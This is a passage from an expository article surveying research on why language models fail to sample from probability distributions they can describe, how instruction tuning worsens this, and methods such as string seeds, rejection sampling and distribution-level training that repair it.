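Rock-paper-scissors avoids some of these problems. Any player who favours one move can be beaten by an opponent who notices. In the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players therefore choose each move a third of the time. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, asked 20 models to reason about the equilibrium and then choose a move. The prompt didn't give the proportions, but all 20 models stated them correctly.

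Each model then played 100 games in separate sessions. With three equally likely options, the largest possible total variation distance is 0.667, which a model reaches by making the same move every time. A player that chose uniformly at random would still average about 0.06 over 100 games because of chance variation.

| Model | TV from equal thirds |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o | 0.163 |
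| o1 | 0.203 |
| Grok 3 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.397 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.637 |
| o3-mini | 0.647 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.657 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.667 |

These ten cover the full range of results. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Much of GPT-4 Turbo's small miss could be due to chance, while Qwen 2.5 Max made the same move in all 100 games. Models built to reason at length before answering, such as o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did no better as a group than the rest.

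The test is too hard on the models in one respect. Against an opponent who plays at random, rock does as well as any other move, so a player who understands the equilibrium perfectly can still choose rock without making a mistake. That defence applies to one game against an unknown opponent, but not to a model that people use repeatedly, because anyone who has seen its record can beat it.

That excuse does not apply to the security-patrol experiment by Gu and colleagues, because the prompt included a warning that an attacker would adapt. Gemini 3.5 Flash was as easy to exploit as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash did only slightly better. An attacker succeeded against it 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% for an even patrol.

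Guo and colleagues also found that most models chose rock too often, even though "paper" is the more common word in every large text collection they checked. When they replaced the names of the moves with random ten-letter strings, the choices were still far from even. Some models were sensitive to the order of the options. Qwen 2.5 Max tended to choose the move listed in the middle. GPT-4.5 usually chose the move that beats the one listed first, playing paper in about 70% of games when the list began with rock. Eleven of the 20 models favoured rock in every order.

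### More distributions, and lists against single calls

In tests by Gu and colleagues, language models failed to sample from ordinary statistical distributions as well as from a few named options. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3 for digits from 0 to 9, decimals between 0 and 1, and values from a normal distribution (the bell curve), with 1,024 independent calls for each combination of model and distribution. In all twelve combinations, a true sampler would produce a match that poor with a probability below 10<sup>−41</sup>. The larger Qwen3 model and the newer Gemini model failed too.

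The models' visible reasoning often described the task correctly. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning correctly gave each of ten digits a probability of 1/10. It then described a call to a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG), which the model did not have, and included the line "the PRNG has generated the number 3". The final answer was 8. The full reasoning may explain the switch, but Google shows only a summary.

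The order of the options affected the choice here too. A model asked to choose evenly from left, right, up, down and fire favoured "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right".

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) report the largest comparison of single calls with lists. In January 2026 they tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. They obtained 1,000 values in one long reply (a "batch") and another 1,000 from independent calls. A set of values passed if a standard test did not reject the target distribution at the 1% level. A true sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

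In batches, the median model passed one distribution out of 15 and the best passed six. With independent calls, ten of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed one, a 70/30 choice between 1 and 0. On that choice, seven of those ten missed by about 0.3, the error a model makes if it always gives the likelier answer. GPT-4o's result in July was therefore typical.

Pass rates exaggerate some of the failures, because a test with 1,000 values will detect a small deviation. The Wasserstein distance, which Zhao and colleagues used, is more informative. It is roughly how far the values would have to move on average to match the target. For uniform decimals between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25. Several batches came within 0.03 of the target, but with independent calls every model's distance was at least 0.15.

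However, these tests count how often each value appears and ignore the order. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced batches in which the digits repeated every ten places. Such a list has perfect proportions, but anyone who has seen the first ten digits can predict the rest. So the better results in batches don't necessarily mean better sampling. Like GPT-4o's lists of 20, they may mostly show that models can get the proportions right when they can see what they have already written.

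The failure also affects ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical exam questions each, one per call, and to spread the correct answers evenly across positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. GPT-4o most often put them at B. A student who knew a model's most frequent position could score above chance by always choosing it.

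In a second task, the same six models wrote 1,000 descriptions of people in coats for an image generator. The prompt gave target shares for gender, ethnicity and coat colour. The gender target was close to half, but GPT-4o made 75% of the people male and Llama 4 Scout made 97% of them female. A fifth of the people should have been Hispanic, but none of GPT-4o's were. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, although the prompt called for seven colours in equal shares. The green coats suggest that a good part of the problem is a tendency to settle on one answer, rather than prejudice absorbed from training text. For gender and ethnicity, that answer would be whichever group the model happens to favour.

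### Newer models

Models differ widely on these tests. Jang and colleagues gave five other models the same test they gave GPT-4o, asking each model for a random number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. A perfect sampler would produce about 87 different numbers.

| Model | Favourite | Share of calls | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
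| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 came far closer to uniform sampling than the other models, but it still wasn't uniform. In one run with a 70/30 target, it gave the more likely answer in 77% of calls, but with a 50/30/20 target it gave the top answer about 95% of the time. All five additional models wrote lists of 20 in nearly perfect proportions, so each can describe a distribution better than it can sample from it, though the gap is smaller for GPT-5.4.

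The most likely number varies less between models when the range is small. Ansari examined 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt. The most likely number was 3 in 30 of them when the range was 1 to 5, and 7 in 28 of them when the range was 1 to 10. When the range was 1 to 100, it was most often 42, but for several models it was another number, such as 73.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (June 2026) covers somewhat newer models in English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave the same integer in both languages, while GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast varied their answers moderately. On a two-way choice in Chinese, GPT-5.1 split its answers 54/46, while Gemini 3.1 picked the same option every time. Some models chose almost evenly in one language and far from evenly in the other. On a task with many options, Qwen 3.6's answers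 were close to uniform in both languages.

Letting the model invent a longer random string doesn't reliably help. In August 2026, *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* reported that when Qwen3.5-27B had to make up random strings as starting points, it repeatedly began them with "K7mP9xQ2", which looks random on its own.

The most recent test is *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026). On 1 September, it asked six systems, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5, for six numbers out of 49. Each system received the request in 200 fresh calls, using the company's default settings, as most customers would. There are almost 14 million possible tickets, so a set of 200 fair draws would contain a repeated ticket only about one time in 700. The paper reports that the systems' answers were concentrated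 on repeated tickets.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 did well on particular tasks, so these results don't show that no current model can sample. They also don't show steady improvement with each release. A good result in one language or with one set of options was a poor predictor of results in other languages or with other options. Anyone who relies on a model for random choices would have to test that model on the specific task.

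### How models compare with people

A model that writes a whole sequence in one reply faces much the same task as a person asked to produce a random sequence in a psychology experiment, since its earlier choices can influence the next one. Many models then switch between outcomes too often, as people do.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models for 20 coin flips at a time. A fair coin changes sides between consecutive flips half the time on average. Most of the models changed sides about 70% of the time, even at high temperatures, compared with about 60% for people. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated heads and tails. Most models also produced too few long runs, though GPT-3.5 was an exception. In Jang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's lists switched at roughly three-quarters of steps.

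Van Koevering and Kleinberg also measured how well a simple statistical model could predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. Guessing 50% for a fair coin gives a mean squared error of 0.25, and the best predictions of human sequences reach slightly above 0.24. The error was 0.149 for Llama 3, whose flips were much easier to predict than people's, and 0.248 for Llama 3.1, whose flips were a little harder to predict than people's.

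An earlier paper, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), found a similar pattern with unfair coins. Models were told the probability of tails and generated 200 sequences of 50 flips at each of 13 settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly followed the stated probability, although two versions of GPT-3.5 became erratic when tails was more likely than heads. But the share of tails varied too little from one sequence to the next, and long runs were too rare. The models mostly alternated heads and tails when the stated probability was exactly 50%, but not when it was 49% or 51%.

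Bigelow and colleagues could partly reproduce these sequences with a formula in which each flip corrects for the last few:

P(next flip is tails) = 2p − m

Here p is the stated probability of tails and m is the share of tails among the last five flips, with the result kept between 0 and 1. If p is 0.6 and four of the last five flips were tails, the chance of another tails is 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4. After five tails in a row it drops to 0.2, whereas with a real coin it would stay at 0.6.

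This is close to Kareev's theory that people try to balance heads and tails over the few responses they can remember. The theory doesn't apply directly to a language model, which has its entire list available. Language models also don't seem to have memorised human examples. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found no coin-flip sequences of ten or more in samples of 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and a large web collection, and only 13 on a statistics forum. Spacing can also reverse the bias. Llama 3 alternated at a rate of 0.65 when it put spaces between the letters and 0.38 when it ran them together.

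Language models also resemble people only in part. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) compared 10,000 sequences of digits from GPT-3.5 with published results from 37 people.

| Share of adjacent pairs | Random digits | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Next digit up (such as 3, 4) | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| Next digit down (such as 4, 3) | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

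People and GPT-3.5 both avoided repeats, and GPT-3.5 produced almost none. People often slipped into counting, but GPT-3.5 counted less often than would happen by chance. It therefore avoided visible patterns more than people did.

The usual human experiment has no close counterpart to the collapse across independent calls. Psychologists ask one person for hundreds of choices in a row and can't erase the memory of each choice before asking for the next, so the person remembers at least the latest ones.

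The nearest human parallel to a model's single coin flip is the first flip in an imagined sequence, which about 80% of people make heads. For single flips at temperature 1, Van Koevering and Kleinberg got heads from Qwen 2.5 in 81% of calls, from GPT-4 in 89% and from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 every time. The human and model figures are hard to compare directly because the human one combines many people who each started once or a few times, while each model figure comes from one system answering afresh each time. The human figure therefore can't show whether a typical person starts with heads about 80% of the time or whether most people always start with heads and a minority always start with tails.

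It is fairer to give the model a record of its earlier answers. When Gu and colleagues included all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's previous digits in each new request, its choices became reasonably uniform, though it still tended to move away from the digit it had just given, as people do. When they included only the last digit, it mostly alternated between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2.

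## What causes the sampling failure and what repairs it

Language models usually become worse at sampling when developers train them to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three families of open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked for 200 single answers for each of the five targets from their test of ten prompts. The mean total variation distance (TV) rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5.

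The base models weren't reliable samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Instruction tuning even helped once, cutting Llama's total variation distance on a 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each base model and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The tuned versions scored at least roughly ten times as high as the base models on a measure of squared deviation from uniform, so their deviations were about three times as large. But the base models also chose 7 most often. Instruction tuning seems to have exaggerated a bias the models had already learned from text.

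The change also appears in the models' probabilities. Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, for a digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first token. The model put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, while its base model put no more than 14% on any digit. The total variation distance from uniform was 0.77 for the tuned model and 0.12 for the base model. For OLMo-3 7B, it was 0.65 for the tuned model and 0.11 for the base model.

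### Which training does the damage

The research institute Ai2 published copies of its OLMo-2 model from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate example answers. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

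West and Potts tested Llama 3.1 after similar stages of a published training recipe called Tulu. The models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their move probabilities and always countered their most likely move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A player choosing uniformly at random would average 0.

| Latest training stage | OLMo-2 7B, mean TV | Llama 3.1 8B, game score | Llama 3.1 70B, game score |
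|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.236 | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Preference optimization | 0.411 | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | −40.1 | −33.6 |

Performance fell at every stage except the last one for the 70B model. The figures show when performance fell, but not how much each kind of training would have lowered it on its own, because each stage builds on the one before.

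The amount of training probably doesn't cause the sampling failure. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the Qwen2.5 chat model but is trained on trillions more tokens that aren't instructions and answers. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the chat model's 0.540.

They also varied the strength of the tuning directly. Subtracting a base model's weights from the tuned model's weights gives the update τ that tuning made. One can then add any share α of that update back to the base model:

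weights = base weights + α × τ

α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the tuned model. α = 1.25 moves a quarter further from the base model than the developers' tuning did.

| α | OLMo-2, base to supervised | Qwen2.5, base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

This experiment also fixes a weakness in the original comparison of base and tuned models, where the base models saw three worked examples before each question while the tuned models saw only the question, in chat format. Here every version got the same prompt. Qwen's TV at α = 1 was 0.459 instead of 0.540, so the difference in prompts probably accounts for about a quarter of the original gap, and the weights for the rest.

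Most of this evidence comes from small models, since companies rarely publish base versions of their largest ones. I still think the case that instruction tuning amplifies the failure is strong, because the comparison of training stages, the coder control and the scaled update all support it.

### Why training for a best answer leads to collapse

Reinforcement learning usually scores one answer at a time. Suppose that a scoring system gives 42 a score of 1.0 as a random number and gives 37 a score of 0.9, perhaps because 42 looks more familiar. A model that answers 42 with probability p, and otherwise 37, earns on average

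1.0p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p

This is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to answer 42 every time. If the two scores were equal, every value of p would score the same, so nothing would push the model towards an even split.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of weight β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(score difference / β). If β is 0.02, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. Two answers that were equally likely at the start would then have probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%.

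Jang and colleagues argue that rewards for single answers select for collapse in this way, but they did not test this. Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 got worse during supervised fine-tuning, before it received any rewards, and Mistral's published recipe includes no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Imitation can produce the same result. Supervised training minimises −log p(answer), averaged over the examples. If a question always appears with the answer A, the minimum is at p(A) = 1. If it appears with A 70 times and B 30 times, the minimum is at p(A) = 0.7. Most instruction data presumably resembles the first case, with one good answer per question, so a model could learn to settle on one answer without any reward for doing so.

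### Giving the model a random number

The repairs help to show what is missing. The simplest is to put a fresh random number in the prompt. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B received the number 0.6394 and a request to pick evenly from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The model split the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that the number fell in the fifth (0.6394 × 7 ≈ 4.48), which corresponds to purple.

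The researchers repeated this with many random numbers and six sizes of Qwen3. For digits from 0 to 9, the models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a standard test of uniformity, and the two smaller ones failed. The bell curve requires harder arithmetic, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed. Larger models also handled a choice among four options with unequal probabilities and a mixture of two bell curves. These larger models already had a working procedure and lacked only the random number.

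GPT-4o's procedure was less dependable. When it applied a sampling rule to a number it had chosen itself, it followed the rule almost every time on three of Jang and colleagues' five targets. It followed the rule in only 37.5% of calls on the uniform choice from 1 to 5, and even less often on one non-uniform target with five options. A good random number would therefore have fixed some of its errors but not all.

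Model size also affects how accurately a model can work through the code of a random-number generator without running it. Given the code and a seed, Qwen3-8B produced the correct digit 97.5% of the time, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version 21.3% of the time. But each call needs a different seed, and when Gu and colleagues let models choose the seed, the models chose some seeds more often than others and the bias returned.

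A model that is given a random number may not use it. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had five models play a game in which each side races seven horses of different speeds, one per round, and can use each horse only once. Choosing uniformly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. In every round, software offered each model a random pick, which it could take or ignore. The weaker models stuck to their own plans even when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium. The stronger ones took the random pick more often after that hint, especially against other strong models. The study is small, with only ten tournaments per pairing, but it separates deciding to randomise from producing the randomness.

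Randomness can also come from the prompt's wording. For simulated survey respondents, Jang and colleagues had software shuffle the answer options, rephrase the question and move the description of the respondent on each call. The mean total variation distance (TV) from real survey answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 questions, random changes to spaces, punctuation and opening words achieved only 13% of that gain. The variation came from different prompts triggering different favourite answers, not from the model sampling in the intended sense. Asking the model for the distribution remained much more accurate.

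### Calling a random-number tool

A model that can run code can use a random number generator, but this can fail in a way that is easy to miss. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python sandbox, the models wrote sensible code that called a standard random function, but the results still repeated across calls. Each call started a new sandbox, and something in the setup had apparently fixed the seed, so the generator started from the same state each time.

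Asking the models to seed the generator from the current time solved this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Calls made at almost the same moment could still return some numbers more often than others, presumably because their clock readings were so close.

Gu and colleagues recommend a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues the sequence instead of restarting it. Anyone checking such a system has to look at results from many separate sessions, because the code and output of any one session look correct.

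### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, describe a prompt that needs neither a tool nor an outside number. It asks the model to write a random string and then use that string to choose an answer. The model works out the conversion itself, often like this:

1. It writes a string of letters, digits and symbols.
2. It replaces each character with its standard numerical code and adds up the codes.
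3. It divides the sum by a convenient number and keeps the remainder.
4. It uses the remainder to select an answer.

For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model could add up the character codes of a string, divide the sum by 10, and answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6 or B if it is 7 to 9. For the short string "k4T", the codes are 107, 52 and 84, which sum to 243. The remainder is 3, so the answer is A.

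The string doesn't have to be very random. Suppose that a model has to choose between two options according to whether the sum is odd or even, and that each character independently has a 70% chance of an odd code. One character would give a 70/30 split. With n characters, the distance from an even split is

½ × 0.4<sup>n</sup>

With five characters, this is about 0.005, a split of 50.5 to 49.5. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version for any number of options. They also prove that a randomly chosen hash function, which is a more complex way to turn a string into a number, can give nearly uniform results even when each character depends on the ones before it.

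This helps explain why GPT-4o failed when it had to invent a number between 0 and 1. If the rule is to answer A below 0.7, the answer depends almost entirely on the first decimal place. With a string, the decoder makes a fresh random draw for each token, and summing the character codes combines the small amounts of randomness from all those draws into one choice, because every character affects the sum.

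The researchers tested five models on five targets. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure on which 0 is a perfect match, for a 30/70 choice and for a nine-way choice with one option at 36% and the other eight at 8% each. On the 30/70 choice, a model that always gave the likelier answer would score 0.117.

| Model | 30/70, plain request | 30/70, string seed | Nine-way, plain request | Nine-way, string seed |
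|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Software generator | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The software generator appears twice in each pair because it had no prompt to change. Its scores aren't zero because each test used only 100 answers at a time. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, scored close to the generator. The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that could use the full history of moves, where the model's average score was near zero, about what a random player would get.

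The method depends on the model converting the string properly. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often fail at this. QwQ-32B sometimes used only the first character, which brought the bias back. Repeated openings such as Qwen3.5-27B's "K7mP9xQ2" are harmless if the rest of the string varies and the model uses all of it, but a model that uses only the first character will make the same choice whenever the opening repeats.

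### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted a classical statistical method called rejection sampling. The model judges proposed answers instead of producing them:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin and proposes 1 or 0.
2. The model reads the target distribution, the coin's odds and the proposal, and decides whether to accept it.
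3. If the model accepts, the proposal becomes the sample. Otherwise the software flips again.

Suppose the target is 70% ones. The model should accept all the ones and three-sevenths of the zeros, about 43%. Out of 100 proposals, it then accepts roughly 50 ones and 21 zeros, which is about 70% ones.

This works even though accepting 43% of the zeros is itself a random choice of the kind that models make badly. Half the proposals require no randomness from the model, and the fair coin limits the effect of errors on the other half. If the model accepted 53% of the zeros instead, the final share of ones would be about 65%, so an error of ten percentage points in the acceptance rate would change the final share by only about five.

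The researchers tested 101 targets, ranging from 0% to 100% ones, and collected 100 samples for each. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of 19.6 percentage points. With rejection sampling, it missed by 6.0 points. A perfect sampler would miss by about 3 points through chance. Rejection sampling cut the error by more than half for most combinations of model and wording.

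Xiao and colleagues credit the algorithm more than the wording, but their control experiment makes this less clear. They removed the outside randomness by proposing 1 every time, and adjusted the stated target so that the correct acceptance rate still covered the full range. More than half of the improvement remained, with an average miss of 0.117, so something about asking the model to accept or reject evidently helped.

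Better reasoning does not explain the improvement. The model usually got the acceptance probability wrong because it left out a constant. When the researchers told it how to include the constant, its calculation became correct but its sampling became less accurate. The average miss rose from 0.117 to 0.183 in the version without the coin, and from 0.060 to 0.073 in the full method.

### Training on whole distributions

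If training on single answers causes much of the failure, training on distributions should reduce it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (May 2026) on 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and kept 12 others for testing.

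They compared two kinds of calibration fine-tuning. The hard-target version is ordinary supervised training, except that the same prompt appears many times with answers freshly drawn from the target distribution. The soft-target version gives the model the correct probability for every possible next token. Suppose the answers are 3, 12 and 15, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is a token. The first token should be 3 or 1, each with a probability of 50%. After a 1, the next token should be 2 with a probability of 60% (0.3/0.5) and 5 with a probability of 40%.

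Both versions reduced the error, measured as Wasserstein distance adjusted for the width of each target, by a median factor of two to four. This held for new families as well as for new parameters of familiar ones. Some of the new families resembled training examples, but one had four separate peaks, and no training family had more than one peak inside its range. The hard-target version's success also suggests that supervised training doesn't inevitably cause collapse. The same loss function can teach sampling if the examples pair a question with a properly distributed set of answers.

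The effects extended to requests that mentioned no distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. Soft-target training raised the share of distinct answers Gemma 3 27B gave to repeated requests from 5.8% to 40.1%. This share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three. More variety doesn't prove better sampling here, though, because nobody had specified the correct distribution of cities.

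Nine of the 12 models scored lower on a set of five short capability tests after either kind of training. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.682 to 0.719. Scores fell most consistently on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have discouraged the models from working through problems. Soft-target training also made seven models worse at producing multiple-choice questions in a usable format.

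### The witness advantage

Reinforcement learning can also teach sampling if the reward depends on many answers at once. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, September 2026) adapts a common method, GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of answers, known as rollouts, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is called the answer's "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

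Scoring the whole group by how well it matches the target teaches the model nothing. Suppose the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and ten rollouts contain nine heads and one tail. The group's TV is 0.2, so every rollout gets a score of −0.2. Subtracting the average, which is also −0.2, leaves zero for all ten.

Arabi and colleagues instead compare each answer's target probability with how often the other rollouts gave the same answer. For a rollout with answer x, the "witness advantage" is

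A = 2(q(x) − frequency of x among the other rollouts)

where q(x) is the target probability. In the example, each rollout that came up heads has eight heads among the other nine, a frequency of 0.889. The single tail has no other tails in its group.

| Answer | Calculation | Witness advantage | After subtracting the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (nine rollouts) | 2(0.7 − 0.889) | −0.38 | −0.10 |
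| Tails (one rollout) | 2(0.3 − 0) | +0.60 | +0.88 |

Training on these values makes tails more likely and heads less likely. Neither answer is wrong, and heads would get a positive advantage in a group with too few heads.

Leaving each rollout out of its own frequency estimate matters most for rare answers. If the estimate for the tail included the tail itself, its frequency would be 0.1 and its advantage would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, while the advantage for heads would barely change. Over many updates, that would push the model towards giving fewer different answers.

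The size of the advantage matters too. In a group of 64, an answer either doesn't appear among the other 63 rollouts or has a frequency of at least 1/63, about 1.6%. A reward based only on whether an answer is too rare or too frequent would therefore be the same for a target of 0.1% as for one of 1%. On distributions with many rare outcomes, training with this simpler reward ended with a median TV of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage.

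Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, for about an hour on one GPU. The next table gives results for 100 targets from five families that were absent from training. "Excess TV" is how much farther the model's samples are from the target distribution than a perfect sampler's would be by chance. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Method | Median excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
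|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

The witness advantage preserved the model's other abilities far better than supervised training did. But it removed only 36% of the excess error on new families, compared with 67% for new parameters of most familiar families and 79% for most training targets. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8% and the trained model gave it 4.1%, still about eight times too high.

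A separate training run used survey opinions and draws from urns of coloured balls, with at most six possible answers. It removed 80 to 92% of the excess error on new prompts of the same kinds and 61 to 72% on book preferences, a task the model had not trained on. It removed 56 to 69% when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from the balls in the urn. The run lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

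The small model's knowledge was patchier than GPT-4o's. For five of six families, it named the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but when it wrote out the probabilities of individual outcomes, the median total variation distance (TV) was 0.71. Some of its sampling errors may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as poor execution.

### What "cannot" means

Jang and colleagues' title states that instruction-tuned models "cannot" sample from distributions they can describe. This fairly summarises how most of the models they tested behaved with their existing weights, a plain request and no outside help. The repairs change different conditions among these, so they support different conclusions about what the models are able to do.

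Adding a random number to the prompt does not change the model's weights, so if the model then samples correctly, it already had the procedure and lacked only an input. String Seed of Thought goes further because it supplies no number. Models that carry it out well can therefore sample correctly, though they do not when asked plainly.

With a tool, the model, code and sandbox together have the ability to sample, which may be all a user needs. When someone has written down the distribution and wants exact draws, ordinary software is more accurate than any of these methods and takes less compute. Training the model makes more sense when the possible answers are hard to list, as with a request for a random city.

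Training also changes the weights, so it shows only what a modified model can do. Still, it rules out the idea that language models are inherently unable to sample. It's less clear whether a few GPU-hours of training teach a new skill or recover one that instruction tuning had suppressed. Base models perform better, which suggests recovery, but they failed on uneven five-way targets, so they probably still had something to learn.

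A failed test is also weaker evidence of inability than it may seem, because a different prompt may work. Jang and colleagues tried eight sampling prompts on GPT-4o, and none worked across their five targets. Misaki and Akiba's string-seed prompt, published the year before, reduced GPT-4o's divergence by 72 to 92% on each of the five targets they tried.

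## Rules, plans and diagnoses that models state but do not follow

A single answer can break most rules, though not a sampling norm, which applies to the distribution of answers. For example, one line that fails to rhyme where it should breaks an ABAB rhyme scheme. Language models also fail at tasks of this kind after stating the rule correctly. Gu and colleagues propose that failed sampling explains part of the knowing-doing gap, but it can't explain cases in which one fixed action is right.

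### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined every concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The researchers then examined how each model used the concepts it had defined correctly.

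| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 |
| Generate: write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit: change an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 0.40 |

The first figure is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing yes or no at random is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1. The first figure therefore means that the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

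In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text in that scheme, it supplied words that didn't rhyme, but it identified the error when it was then asked to judge the result.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly had fronts and nothing behind them. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which leads to visible mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define it and write it wrongly. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, can therefore show whether a person understands the concept.

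In formal terms, an interpretation f labels every possible example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. S is a keystone set if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a correct definition is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

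### Slips and misunderstandings

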